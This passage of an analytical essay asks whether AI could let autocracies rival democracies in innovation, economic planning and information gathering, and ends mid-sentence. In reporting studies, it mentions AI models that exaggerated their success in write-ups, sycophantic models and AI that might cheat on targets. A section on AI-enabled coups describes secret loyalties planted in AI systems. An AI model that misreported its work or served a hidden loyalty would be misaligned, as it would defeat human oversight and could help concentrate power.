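Democracies produce more patents than autocracies, but they are also richer, and researchers disagree about whether democracy is the cause. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 to compare changes in innovation in countries that became democratic with changes over the same years in countries that did not. They found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

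Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion with data on 132 countries from 1980 to 2017. They measured innovation by patent and trademark applications, and used past values of the variables to separate cause from effect. This method depends on assumptions that are hard to check, and a trademark can protect a new brand that involves no new technology.

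Like the studies of democracy and growth, neither can settle what happens at the frontier, because few of the leading inventor countries changed their form of government in these decades. Patent counts are also easy to inflate. Frey reports that Chinese officials, under pressure to meet targets, have filled the registries with low-value patents, which would make an autocracy look more inventive than it is.

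### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that an autocracy can encourage invention. It examines whether Chinese police bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, whether the technology reduced later unrest, and whether the firms that supplied it became more innovative.

They collected reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global news database. They combined these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts and with the software that 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms had registered with a ministry. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

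Police in China bought more AI in the three months after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Richer or faster-changing places might have had both more protests and more AI, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in the country. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The same police forces also bought more cameras, later hired fewer officers, and gave a larger share of the new hires desk jobs.

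Police AI seems to have curbed unrest. Weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest where police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, and half as much effect where they also had more cameras. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect more modern local government. However, the estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

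The contracts also seem to have made the suppliers more productive. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, it released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. Police work could help a firm make better software for shops because the same data can train both. These firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, and they were more likely to start exporting afterwards.

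Part of the gain might have come from political connections, so Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a different kind of agency in a place with similar unrest. The firms with security contracts still released almost 10 more products. After adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant. The difference was significant when they used unrest predicted from the weather.

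Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these products were small improvements on existing technology. They found no sign that other facial-recognition firms lost out, but they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers away from other fields. They also do not think that repression explains most of the progress in Chinese AI. Beraja told MIT's news office that the study does not contradict the evidence that democracy raises growth (Dizikes 2023, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*).

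The study shows that an autocracy can support invention when the invention helps it stay in power. Beraja and colleagues see the same pattern in Soviet aerospace and in the chemical industry of imperial Germany. A ruler who needs a firm's next product also has less reason to seize the firm. But facial recognition is an easy case, because it threatened few of the Party's business allies. A technology that ruined a state bank or the national oil company would be a much harder test.

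### Political control in China and powerful firms in America

Frey thinks the Chinese government is weakening innovation outside such favoured fields by steering licences, credit and contracts towards politically reliable conglomerates. Its anti-corruption campaigns have also made loyalty a condition of survival, so provincial officials no longer experiment as they did earlier in the boom. The most inventive companies, like the AI laboratory DeepSeek, tend to have few political connections, and the law gives them little protection if they fall out of favour.

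Research on Chinese firms offers some support. Aghion and Bircan describe a 2016 lecture by the economist Fabrizio Zilibotti, who compared firms that do research with firms that don't. In Taiwan, as firms approached the frontier, productivity growth slowed much less in those that did research. In China it slowed just as fast in both groups, which suggests that research money was going to the wrong places.

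Beraja's group and Frey could both be right. The police contracts date from 2013 to 2019 and concern one industry, while Frey is writing about the whole economy and more recent controls. But Frey's essay is an interpretation of history and doesn't measure how much those controls have reduced innovation.

Frey worries about the United States as well. Non-compete contracts stop employees from taking their knowledge to new firms, and established companies lobby for longer patents and for licences that newcomers struggle to get. In 2025 Nvidia supplied about 92 percent of the specialised chips used to train large language models, and Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI had about 70 percent of the commercial market for the models. Competition has since become much closer, and Anthropic and Google now sell models about as capable as OpenAI's.

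Several of Frey's examples of decline are democracies. Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, but about two-thirds of Japan's research went into improving production processes, and its large industrial groups did poorly when software became more important. France and Italy also grew quickly after the Second World War by directing investment through the state, then struggled to adapt. All three countries had elections and free speech, but in Frey's account they gave new firms too little room. Among liberal institutions, openness to new firms may therefore matter more for frontier growth than elections do.

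Later results have weakened one of Frey's arguments. Frey doubted that making language models larger would lead to breakthroughs, partly because they scored only about 5 percent on a reasoning test called ARC. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent on a harder version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. A few very large companies produced that progress, although they competed fiercely with one another.

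### How much research AI does now

The best measurements come from AI companies studying their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. OpenAI said it had built the equivalent of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic estimated the same month that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

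AI is much better at some parts of research than at others. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September data. People still set the priorities, decided which results to pursue and often had to step in. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

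AI is also getting better at deciding which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power each needed to make the same progress. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and much of science has neither.

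The research group Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two models had to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both also exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

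### What a closed country could automate

**Producing ideas** is the part of discovery that a closed country could automate most easily. It could run thousands of AI researchers without letting any of them publish freely or leave the country. They could question theories of physics inside a data centre but would have no way to become public dissidents, as the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov did. If AI did most scientific work, the state would therefore have less reason to tolerate independent-minded scientists.

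In the simplified model, the protected country got stuck at 60 percent of the frontier because its n was 0.90 instead of 0.98. If AI raised its n to 0.94, only halfway to 0.98, the country would eventually reach the frontier (0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.94) = 1). But n measures a country's inventing relative to the frontier's growth, so AI that sped up invention equally in free and closed countries would leave n unchanged. To catch up, the closed country would have to gain more from AI than its rivals did.

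Choosing problems is harder to automate, because somebody has to decide what the research is for. In a free country, thousands of companies, universities and foundations make different bets, and some pay for projects that everyone else thinks are hopeless. A ruler could imitate this by funding many rival teams of AI researchers, and cheap AI research would allow more bets for the same money. But he would still have to leave the teams alone. Otherwise they would tend to produce what he wants, just as the Chinese police contracts produced more of the kind of software the government wanted to buy.

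Machines can test results more fully in some fields than in others. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program, and the result doesn't depend on what officials want to hear. A new drug or crop has to work outside the computer, and someone has to report honestly when it fails. The exaggerated write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment suggest that AI systems doing research need critics too. Other AI systems could fill that role, but a minister who had promised the ruler a breakthrough might prefer a lenient critic.

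Even if machines do the research, a ruler must still make the political decision whether to let new products ruin old businesses. If AI speeds up invention, he will face that decision more often. In a limited-access order, the threatened firms belong to the people whose support keeps him in power. He might be able to pay them off, particularly if their firms were automated and only a few owners stood to lose. He could also keep the old firms and give them the new technology, as South Korea's military rulers often did with their favoured conglomerates. That works best when the technology improves an existing business, and badly when it makes the business obsolete.

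AI seems likely to weaken the argument for free inquiry more than the argument for open markets. A country without free universities might one day match its rivals' research, yet still fall behind because it was slow to use the results. Free countries could also become slow to use new discoveries if established firms gained enough political influence, as Frey fears.

### Would a censored AI do worse research?

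Censorship might harm research done by AI less than it harmed research done by people, because a company can build one model that avoids forbidden subjects for the public and use another without those limits in its own laboratory. A Soviet biologist could not easily believe in genetics at work and reject it in public. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to public services and exempt systems that companies and research institutes use only internally.

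Many subjects also have little to do with politics. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre can still design a better battery. Censorship would probably do more damage in economics, public health and social science, where the evidence may embarrass the government.

However, censorship can sometimes affect unrelated work. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50 percent more likely to write seriously insecure code for non-political tasks when the request mentioned a subject that the Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, but suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line might have had side effects. The test covered only one model and a few trigger words, so it gives researchers reason to look for such effects in research but does not show that they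 are large.

A government could do more harm by interfering with research conclusions. If officials trained every model in the country to reject a true theory, as Lysenko's supporters trained students to reject genetics, no independent scientist would be left to object. Foreign models and journals would still contain the theory, but only researchers with access to them could find it.

### Chinese laboratories

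By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones. China has strict censorship and no competitive elections, so this small gap is evidence against the idea that only a free society can work near the frontier. Chinese laboratories have also developed new methods, and researchers elsewhere adopted some of DeepSeek's for training models to reason. In facial recognition, where the state was a major customer, Beraja and colleagues report that Chinese firms took the top four places in an American government test of accuracy.

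Too many other things differ for the gap to measure the effect of political institutions. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and with equal access they might have been closer or even ahead. But following is easier than leading, because Chinese laboratories can read American papers, study American products and avoid approaches that have already failed. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a comparison of public models may understate their lead.

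A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured doubled about every three months, so a laboratory six months behind on that measure would need about four times as much computing power to make the same progress. If AI were doing most of the research, the leader could use its advantage to extend its lead.

China's AI industry is also not a clear example of a closed order, because private laboratories compete for users and engineers, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. China's success in AI may therefore owe a good deal to the relatively open parts of its economy. The government has so far had strong reasons to leave them open, since AI promises economic growth and military power.

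The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese laboratory took the lead and kept it without having more chips than its American rivals, because it would then be inventing without a leader to follow. Even then, it would be unclear whether the Party would let the new technology displace the state companies that depend on the Party's protection.

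## Can AI give a closed government the information that markets and free speech provide?

A country with good technology still has to find out what its people want, what things cost to make and which of its policies are failing. Free countries learn much of this from prices, newspapers and elections, while Soviet planners relied on reports from factory managers and officials. AI could make central planning more workable, because it can record and analyse far more information than any ministry could. It would help less with what people hide out of fear, and it would not force a ruler to act on bad news.

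### Why planners know too little

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information, because it is scattered in fragments among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty and filling them. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics leave most of it out because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, as when a national total for steel omits which cities the steel is in.

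Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. Suppose a tin mine closes. A planner would have to find out who uses tin, what each of them could use instead and how much they would lose by switching. In a market, the price of tin rises, and each user decides how to respond without needing to know that a mine has closed. A food company that can easily switch to glass jars does so, while a manufacturer that can't do without tin pays more.

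He added that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a planner could make one good plan and keep to it. An economy that AI was changing quickly would therefore be especially hard to plan.

### The claim that AI favours central control

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Dictatorships send information to one place, which worked badly when people had to read it all. But machine learning improves with more data, so Harari thinks centralization could become a decisive advantage. A government that ignored privacy and combined the records of a billion people would get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. His main example is medicine, where a dictator could order everyone to have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records.

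Medicine is a favourable example because people change what they say and do when they know the government is watching, but their genes stay the same.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer has long argued that very open and very closed countries are both stable, and that those in between are the most likely to break down. In *Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation to favour closed, consolidated political systems* (2025), he expects AI to make both extremes more fragile at first, and later to strengthen closed systems and weaken open ones, unless freely available models spread the technology widely. But a stable government can preside over a stagnant economy for decades, as North Korea's has, so we can infer little about growth from his forecast.

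### Information that exists only when people choose

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI will get much better at combining information that somebody already has. They doubt that it can replace markets in drawing out information that nobody has stated. Most people couldn't say how much extra they would pay for a quieter flat, but they find out when they have to choose between a quiet flat and a cheaper, noisier one. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib take from Hayek's later work, the information doesn't exist until someone makes the choice.

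AI can predict many such choices, but it learns to do so from choices people made at real prices. A planner who abolished prices would gradually run out of useful data, and might then need prices from a market economy elsewhere to know what things cost.

A planner could get around part of this problem by letting consumers choose. A state that owned every shop could still charge different prices in different towns and watch what people bought, as private companies do. Soviet planners found it harder to get information about production, because factory managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets. If machines ran the factories, fewer managers would have a reason to lie, although AI systems trained to meet targets might also learn to cheat. Full automation would therefore weaken Hayek's argument more for production than for consumption. It would help planners least with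 new products, since nobody has yet had a chance to buy or refuse them.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that even a perfect planner could not improve on a well-functioning market for everyone. This follows from a standard theorem in economics that in competitive markets without failures such as pollution or monopoly, any change that makes one person better off makes somebody else worse off. But real markets have such failures, and a closed country only needs to match its rivals to take away their growth advantage.

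A closed country can also keep its markets. China and Singapore both have prices and competing firms without competitive elections. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong objection to a planned economy, but a much weaker one to autocracy.

### When headquarters knows what the shop manager knows

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) are less confident than Goldstein and Salib that local knowledge will stay local. They model a company, such as a chain of cafés, with a headquarters and several local managers, and ask who should own the cafés.

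If only the manager can know what her customers like, she should own the café. Headquarters can't run it well without her, and she will put more effort into learning about the neighbourhood if she can profit from it independently. But if AI can record what she knows and send it to headquarters, central ownership may be better, because headquarters can coordinate all the cafés. In the model, it is certainly better when:

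λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with the others. N is the number of cafés, K is the number that headquarters has the capacity to coordinate, and α is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could still get on her own. For a chain of 100 cafés, the condition gives these thresholds:

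| Cafés that headquarters can coordinate | Coordination gain needed if α = 0.2 | Coordination gain needed if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 times | 7.6 times |
| 50 | 2.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 100 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

AI makes central control more attractive in this model in two ways. It lets the managers' knowledge travel, and it raises K.

Some companies moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and when to give away free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig link such concentration to information technology,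 though retailing also changed in many other ways over those decades.

They acknowledge that AI does worse in rare situations, where it has little data to learn from, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also give local decision-makers knowledge held at the centre. Managers at a restaurant chain's headquarters know a lot about marketing and supply, but an independent owner with good AI might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support large conclusions about command economies.

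Running Walmart centrally is very different from planning a whole economy. Walmart's central managers learn from what shoppers buy at its prices, and they can compare those prices with competitors'. If Walmart were badly run, it would also lose customers to other shops, a warning that a state running every shop would not get.

AI could also reduce the knowledge available to everyone. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people add to society's general knowledge when they learn for themselves. If AI does their learning for them, they contribute less, and in the extreme case useful general knowledge gradually disappears. This would reduce free countries' advantage, since they rely more on what independent people find out.

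### Why people hide bad news from dictators

Governments also need to know whether their policies are working. Officials who know a policy has failed often keep quiet to protect their posts, and ordinary citizens often do so to stay out of prison, so a dictator hears less about failures the more he punishes criticism.

China's Great Leap Forward shows how much harm this can do. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government moved peasants into communes and demanded huge increases in grain and steel production. Officials risked punishment for reporting modest harvests, so they competed to report enormous ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the true figure was about 200 million.

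The state then took its share of the reported harvest. If a commune grew 100 tonnes of grain, reported 200 and owed the state a quarter, it handed over 50 tonnes instead of 25, leaving its members 50 tonnes to live on instead of 75. China kept exporting grain while peasants starved. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

India was also very poor but had elections and a fairly free press, and it had no famine on this scale after independence. The economist Amartya Sen argued that newspapers and opposition parties make it hard for a government to ignore mass starvation. But he also pointed out that China did better than India at reducing ordinary hunger and disease, which attract less attention than famine.

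*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how the problem can get worse over time. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, and they are less likely to prevent his next mistake.

### What surveillance can and can't find out

AI could help a dictator by measuring things directly. Economists already use satellite images to detect exaggerated growth figures, and a ruler could use them to check his own officials. Satellites and crop models would have exposed the false harvest reports of 1958. A speaker in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* says more generally that a government could rely on machines instead of officials who have their own interests.

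But officials can misuse the new tools. During the pandemic, Chinese phones displayed a health code that determined whether people could travel. In 2022 several banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to stop them coming to protest.

It is harder to measure what people think. People who fear repression censor themselves, which leaves less useful information for training AI. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real censorship model from a Chinese company. Training on more self-censored posts hardly improved the model's accuracy, but adding Chinese-language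 posts from Twitter, where people could speak freely, improved it significantly.

Yang's result suggests that closed countries benefit from free speech elsewhere, much as the Soviets in the joke needed other countries' prices. But people in China write differently from Chinese speakers abroad, and Law (2026) reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that foreign data does not fully make up for the missing information. Human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Yang also tested only one narrow task, and Farrell described that test in 2023. Newer models contain far more information about the world and might infer a good deal from what people leave unsaid.

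A government could also read people's conversations with chatbots. Many people ask chatbots about debts or illnesses that they would never mention to an official. A dictator might learn more about what people really think from these conversations than from any earlier source, but people would become less candid once they realised he was reading them.

Searching for opponents can make the information problem worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the police act on these flags, they frighten many loyal citizens into saying less. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't solve this because opponents are so rare, but a system that was 99.999 percent accurate would flag only about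 ten innocent people. Their other argument, which seems stronger to me, is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so a model that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) fear that AI will reinforce a ruler's errors. If he believes a region is disloyal, he sends more police there, and they make more arrests. An AI system that learns from arrest records then rates the region as more dangerous, so he sends even more police. The same thing can happen in a democracy, but there its victims can protest, sue or tell a journalist. In a dictatorship, the officials and the algorithm may have the same bias, and nobody else can safely object.

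AI advisers could also flatter a ruler. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models tend to express views their users share, partly because people rate such answers highly during training. A dictator could order a more honest model, but its developers would have to risk showing him answers he disliked. The paper also describes experiments in which AI helped people with opposing views find statements they could all support. Democracies could therefore use AI to improve their information, although AI-generated falsehoods could make it worse.

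### Having to act on bad news

Mao's ignorance explains only part of the Great Leap Forward's failure. By early 1959 he knew that officials had exaggerated the harvest, and he asked for lower targets. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts. The pressure to report good harvests returned, and the worst year of the famine came afterwards. Better data might have helped in 1958, but by the summer of 1959 the main problem was that nobody could overrule Mao.

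China's zero-COVID policy is a recent and much milder example. The government had detailed information about infections and travel, yet it kept strict lockdowns for nearly three years. It relaxed them in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities. The protests may not have been decisive, since the economic damage was also growing. But a lack of data probably didn't cause the delay.

Elections can force a change the government doesn't want. In India, Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in 1975, censored the press and sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure. Gandhi called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, but voters removed her. Courts can act faster and don't have to judge whether a policy is wise. President Truman seized America's steel mills in April 1952 and returned them less than two months later, after the Supreme Court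 ruled that he had no power to take them.

AI affects these functions of democracy differently. One traditional argument for voting is that it combines many people's judgements. If each voter independently has a 51 percent chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority will be right about 74 percent of the time with 1,001 voters and about 98 percent with 10,001. Goldstein and Salib concede that this benefit will matter less if AI can accurately predict the results of policies. The power to remove a government would remain just as useful, because a ruler can ignore an accurate prediction.

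A simple model separates the time it takes to discover a failure from the time it takes to correct it:

average years a failing policy lasts = 1 ÷ p + 1 ÷ r

Each year there is a chance p that the government learns of the failure and, once it knows, a chance r that somebody makes it change course. The values in this table are hypothetical:

| | p | r | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed country | 25% | 20% | 9 years |
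| Closed country whose AI reveals every failure within a year | 100% | 20% | 6 years |
| Open country | 50% | 50% | 4 years |

AI helps the closed country a lot in this example, but its bad policies still last longer than the open country's. The result would change if r were higher. A dictator who wants to change course can do so quickly, while a democracy may spend years debating the change. Colleagues can also remove a leader without an election, as the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. This could help explain why autocracies with strong institutions seem to have grown faster than those under one-man rule.

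Much of the growth advantage that rich, open countries have over the poorest comes from rarely having deep slumps. AI could remove part of that advantage if closed countries have worse slumps because their rulers discover mistakes too late, but it would change much less if the cause is that nobody can make those rulers correct their mistakes. No study has measured how much each cause contributes, and many slumps have other causes, such as wars and falling export prices.

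Central control by AI could also make mistakes larger. Harari sees an advantage in a central authority being able to update billions of AI doctors at once, but a wrong update would reach all of them just as quickly. When thousands of firms and local governments make their own decisions, some avoid mistakes that others make, and the others can copy them. An economy that followed one system's advice might make fewer small mistakes but still suffer deeper slumps.

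## Would a ruler who no longer needs people still protect investors and rivals?

Good information does little for growth if people expect the ruler to seize whatever they build, or to shut any firm that competes with his supporters. Rulers have held back partly because supporters could desert a ruler who plundered too much, and investors could stop investing. With loyal AI officials, police and soldiers, a ruler would need fewer supporters, and if he owned enough machines, he would need fewer investors. He could plunder more freely, but he would also have fewer supporters to protect from competition.

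### Why it matters how many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory explains economic policy by assuming that leaders want to stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues use "selectorate" for everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. In a democracy both groups are large. In a one-party state the selectorate may include millions of party members, but the leader may need the support of only a few hundred of them.

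Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. He could give 1,000 supporters $1 million each, or 10 million supporters $100 each. Spending the money on courts, roads and schools might instead be worth $300 to every citizen. With these numbers, he does better to hand out cash if he needs fewer than about 3.3 million supporters, and to provide public services if he needs more.

The size of the selectorate matters too, because a supporter who helps a rival into power may not get a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival needs 1,000 people, the deserter has an even chance of a place when the rival can choose from 2,000 nobles, but only a one in a thousand chance when he can choose from a million party members. A dictator with a large party can therefore keep his supporters loyal quite cheaply and spend the rest as he likes.

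The theory is hard to test on dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the theory's main concepts make sense in countries without working rules for replacing a leader. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) examines East Asia, which is also an awkward case. South Korea's generals answered to few people but still expanded schools and industry, perhaps because they feared North Korea and unrest at home.

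How a leader responds to the threat of revolution also seems to depend on where the government's money comes from. He can give people more of what they want, or he can take away the freedoms they would use to organise, such as a free press. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with income that needed little work from their citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to suppress those freedoms, while other governments tended to provide more and become more democratic. Income from AI would also need little work from citizens, so this result suggests that a ruler who had it and feared a revolution would suppress those freedoms too.

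### When machines replace the supporters

Even a leader who ignores the law has needed people to carry out his orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but their special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours.

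Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally instead of the law. Someone who helped build the systems, such as the head of an AI company, could give them a secret loyalty that their buyers did not notice. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers.

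Goldstein and Salib mostly expect liberal institutions to cope well with AI, but in an interview with Forethought they discussed why loyal AI officials and armies could make autocracy more competitive. A dictator would no longer have to spend money on a human coalition or appoint loyal but incompetent people.

The dictator would probably still need a coalition. If machines replaced 100,000 soldiers, he would depend on whoever could reprogram them and whoever supplied their chips and spare parts. He would have fewer people to watch, but a single disloyal engineer might be more dangerous than a disloyal general.

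Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, suggests one reason for hope in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. AI could be more transparent than people, which would let rival groups check how a system worked and prove it to one another. For example, a parliament might be able to inspect how engineers trained an AI army, whereas it cannot inspect a general's loyalties. The inspection would protect the parliament only if the president could not retrain the army afterwards.

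A smaller coalition could slow growth, because nobody could restrain the ruler, and autocracies under one-man rule seem to have grown more slowly than those with working institutions. But it could also help growth, because the ruler would have less need for the monopolies that hold a limited-access order together. If he did not need a telephone monopolist's support, for example, he could let a better company drive the monopolist out of business. Whether he would depends on what he gains from growth.

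### How much would a selfish ruler take?

In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson argued that even a selfish ruler limits his taxes, because heavy taxes shrink the economy he taxes. If he and his allies own part of that economy, he has reason to tax even less, because they also lose income as owners when it shrinks.

A simple version of their argument is:

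output = 100 × (1 − t)

ruling group's income = output × [t + F × (1 − t)]

Here t is the tax rate and F is the ruling group's share of the income left after tax. The group takes the most when:

t = 1 − 1 ÷ [2 × (1 − F)]

If F is a half or more, the best tax rate for the group is zero.

| Ruling group's share of after-tax income | Tax rate it chooses | Output | Ruling group receives | Everyone else receives |
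|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31 | 31 |
| 40% | 17% | 83 | 42 | 42 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 0% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

As the group's share rises from nothing to a half, it taxes less, output doubles and everyone gains. Beyond a half, output cannot rise further, so whatever the group gains comes from other people. A ruler who owned nearly all the AI would be in the bottom row. He would have a strong incentive to keep the economy productive, but his subjects would be worse off than under a ruler who owned nothing and taxed them at 50 percent.

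The same reasoning applies to democracies. McGuire and Olson thought an elected majority would take less than a dictator because its members earn much of the country's income themselves. If the majority earns 40 percent of after-tax income, it chooses a tax of about 17 percent. If automation then eliminates its wages and it owns no capital, its share falls to zero and it chooses a tax of 50 percent, which cuts output from 83 to 50. Automation could push a democracy towards heavier taxes while giving a dictator with large holdings a reason to tax lightly. Voters who owned shares in AI would have more reason to keep taxes low.

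This comparison is too favourable to the dictator, because it assumes his group owns a share of everything. Real rulers own particular companies and want to protect them. Suppose a newcomer would earn 30 a year but take 10 of that from the ruler's company. The country would gain 20, but the ruler would lose 10, so he would block the newcomer unless he could collect more than a third of its income.

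Tunisia under President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fits this pattern. In *All in the Family* (2014), the World Bank economists Bob Rijkers, Caroline Freund and Antonio Nucifora examined 220 firms owned by Ben Ali's relatives and associates. These firms earned about a fifth of private-sector profits in 2010 but employed about 1 percent of private-sector workers. The government was more likely to require permission for new firms and to restrict foreign investors in the industries where these firms operated. A ruler who owned one dominant AI company might restrict other AI companies in the same way.

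How long a ruler expects to stay in power also matters. The ruler with no stake collects 25 a year in taxes. Suppose he could instead seize everything, gain 100 at once and collect nothing afterwards. If he has a 40 percent chance of losing power each year, and values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, his present and future taxes are worth about 58 to him, so he does better to seize everything. If AI guards cut that risk to 5 percent a year, the taxes are worth about 256, and he does better to leave people's property alone.

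But seizure might not end production if AI could run the businesses without their owners. If the seized firms earned the ruler more than 25 a year, he would gain by taking them no matter how secure he was. Rulers of oil-producing countries gained from nationalising the oil industry even though this made it less productive.

### Would investors believe his promises?

A ruler may intend to leave investors alone and still fail to convince them. Charles II of England stopped payment on much of his debt in 1672, and his lenders could do little about it. North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that Parliament's power after the revolution of 1688 made the king's promises credible. They point to the government's debt, which grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and to the interest rate it paid, which fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to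 3 percent by the 1730s.

Later research weakened the argument. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high for decades after the revolution and rose and fell with wars. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark found that returns on English land and other private investments barely changed around 1688, probably because those investments were already fairly secure. So Parliament's new power may have mattered more to the government's lenders than to people who built workshops.

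Some autocrats have reassured investors without relying on a parliament. Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer argued in *Investment without Democracy* (2011) that a ruling party can restrain its leader if its members can organise against him. They found more private investment in autocracies where the ruling party was well established, and used the theory to explain why investment grew in China after Mao. AI could undo this protection, because party members can threaten a leader only if he needs them to run the country.

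The cost of losing that protection can be large. Investors who can earn a safe return r elsewhere need the following return in a country where the ruler has a chance p of seizing everything in a given year:

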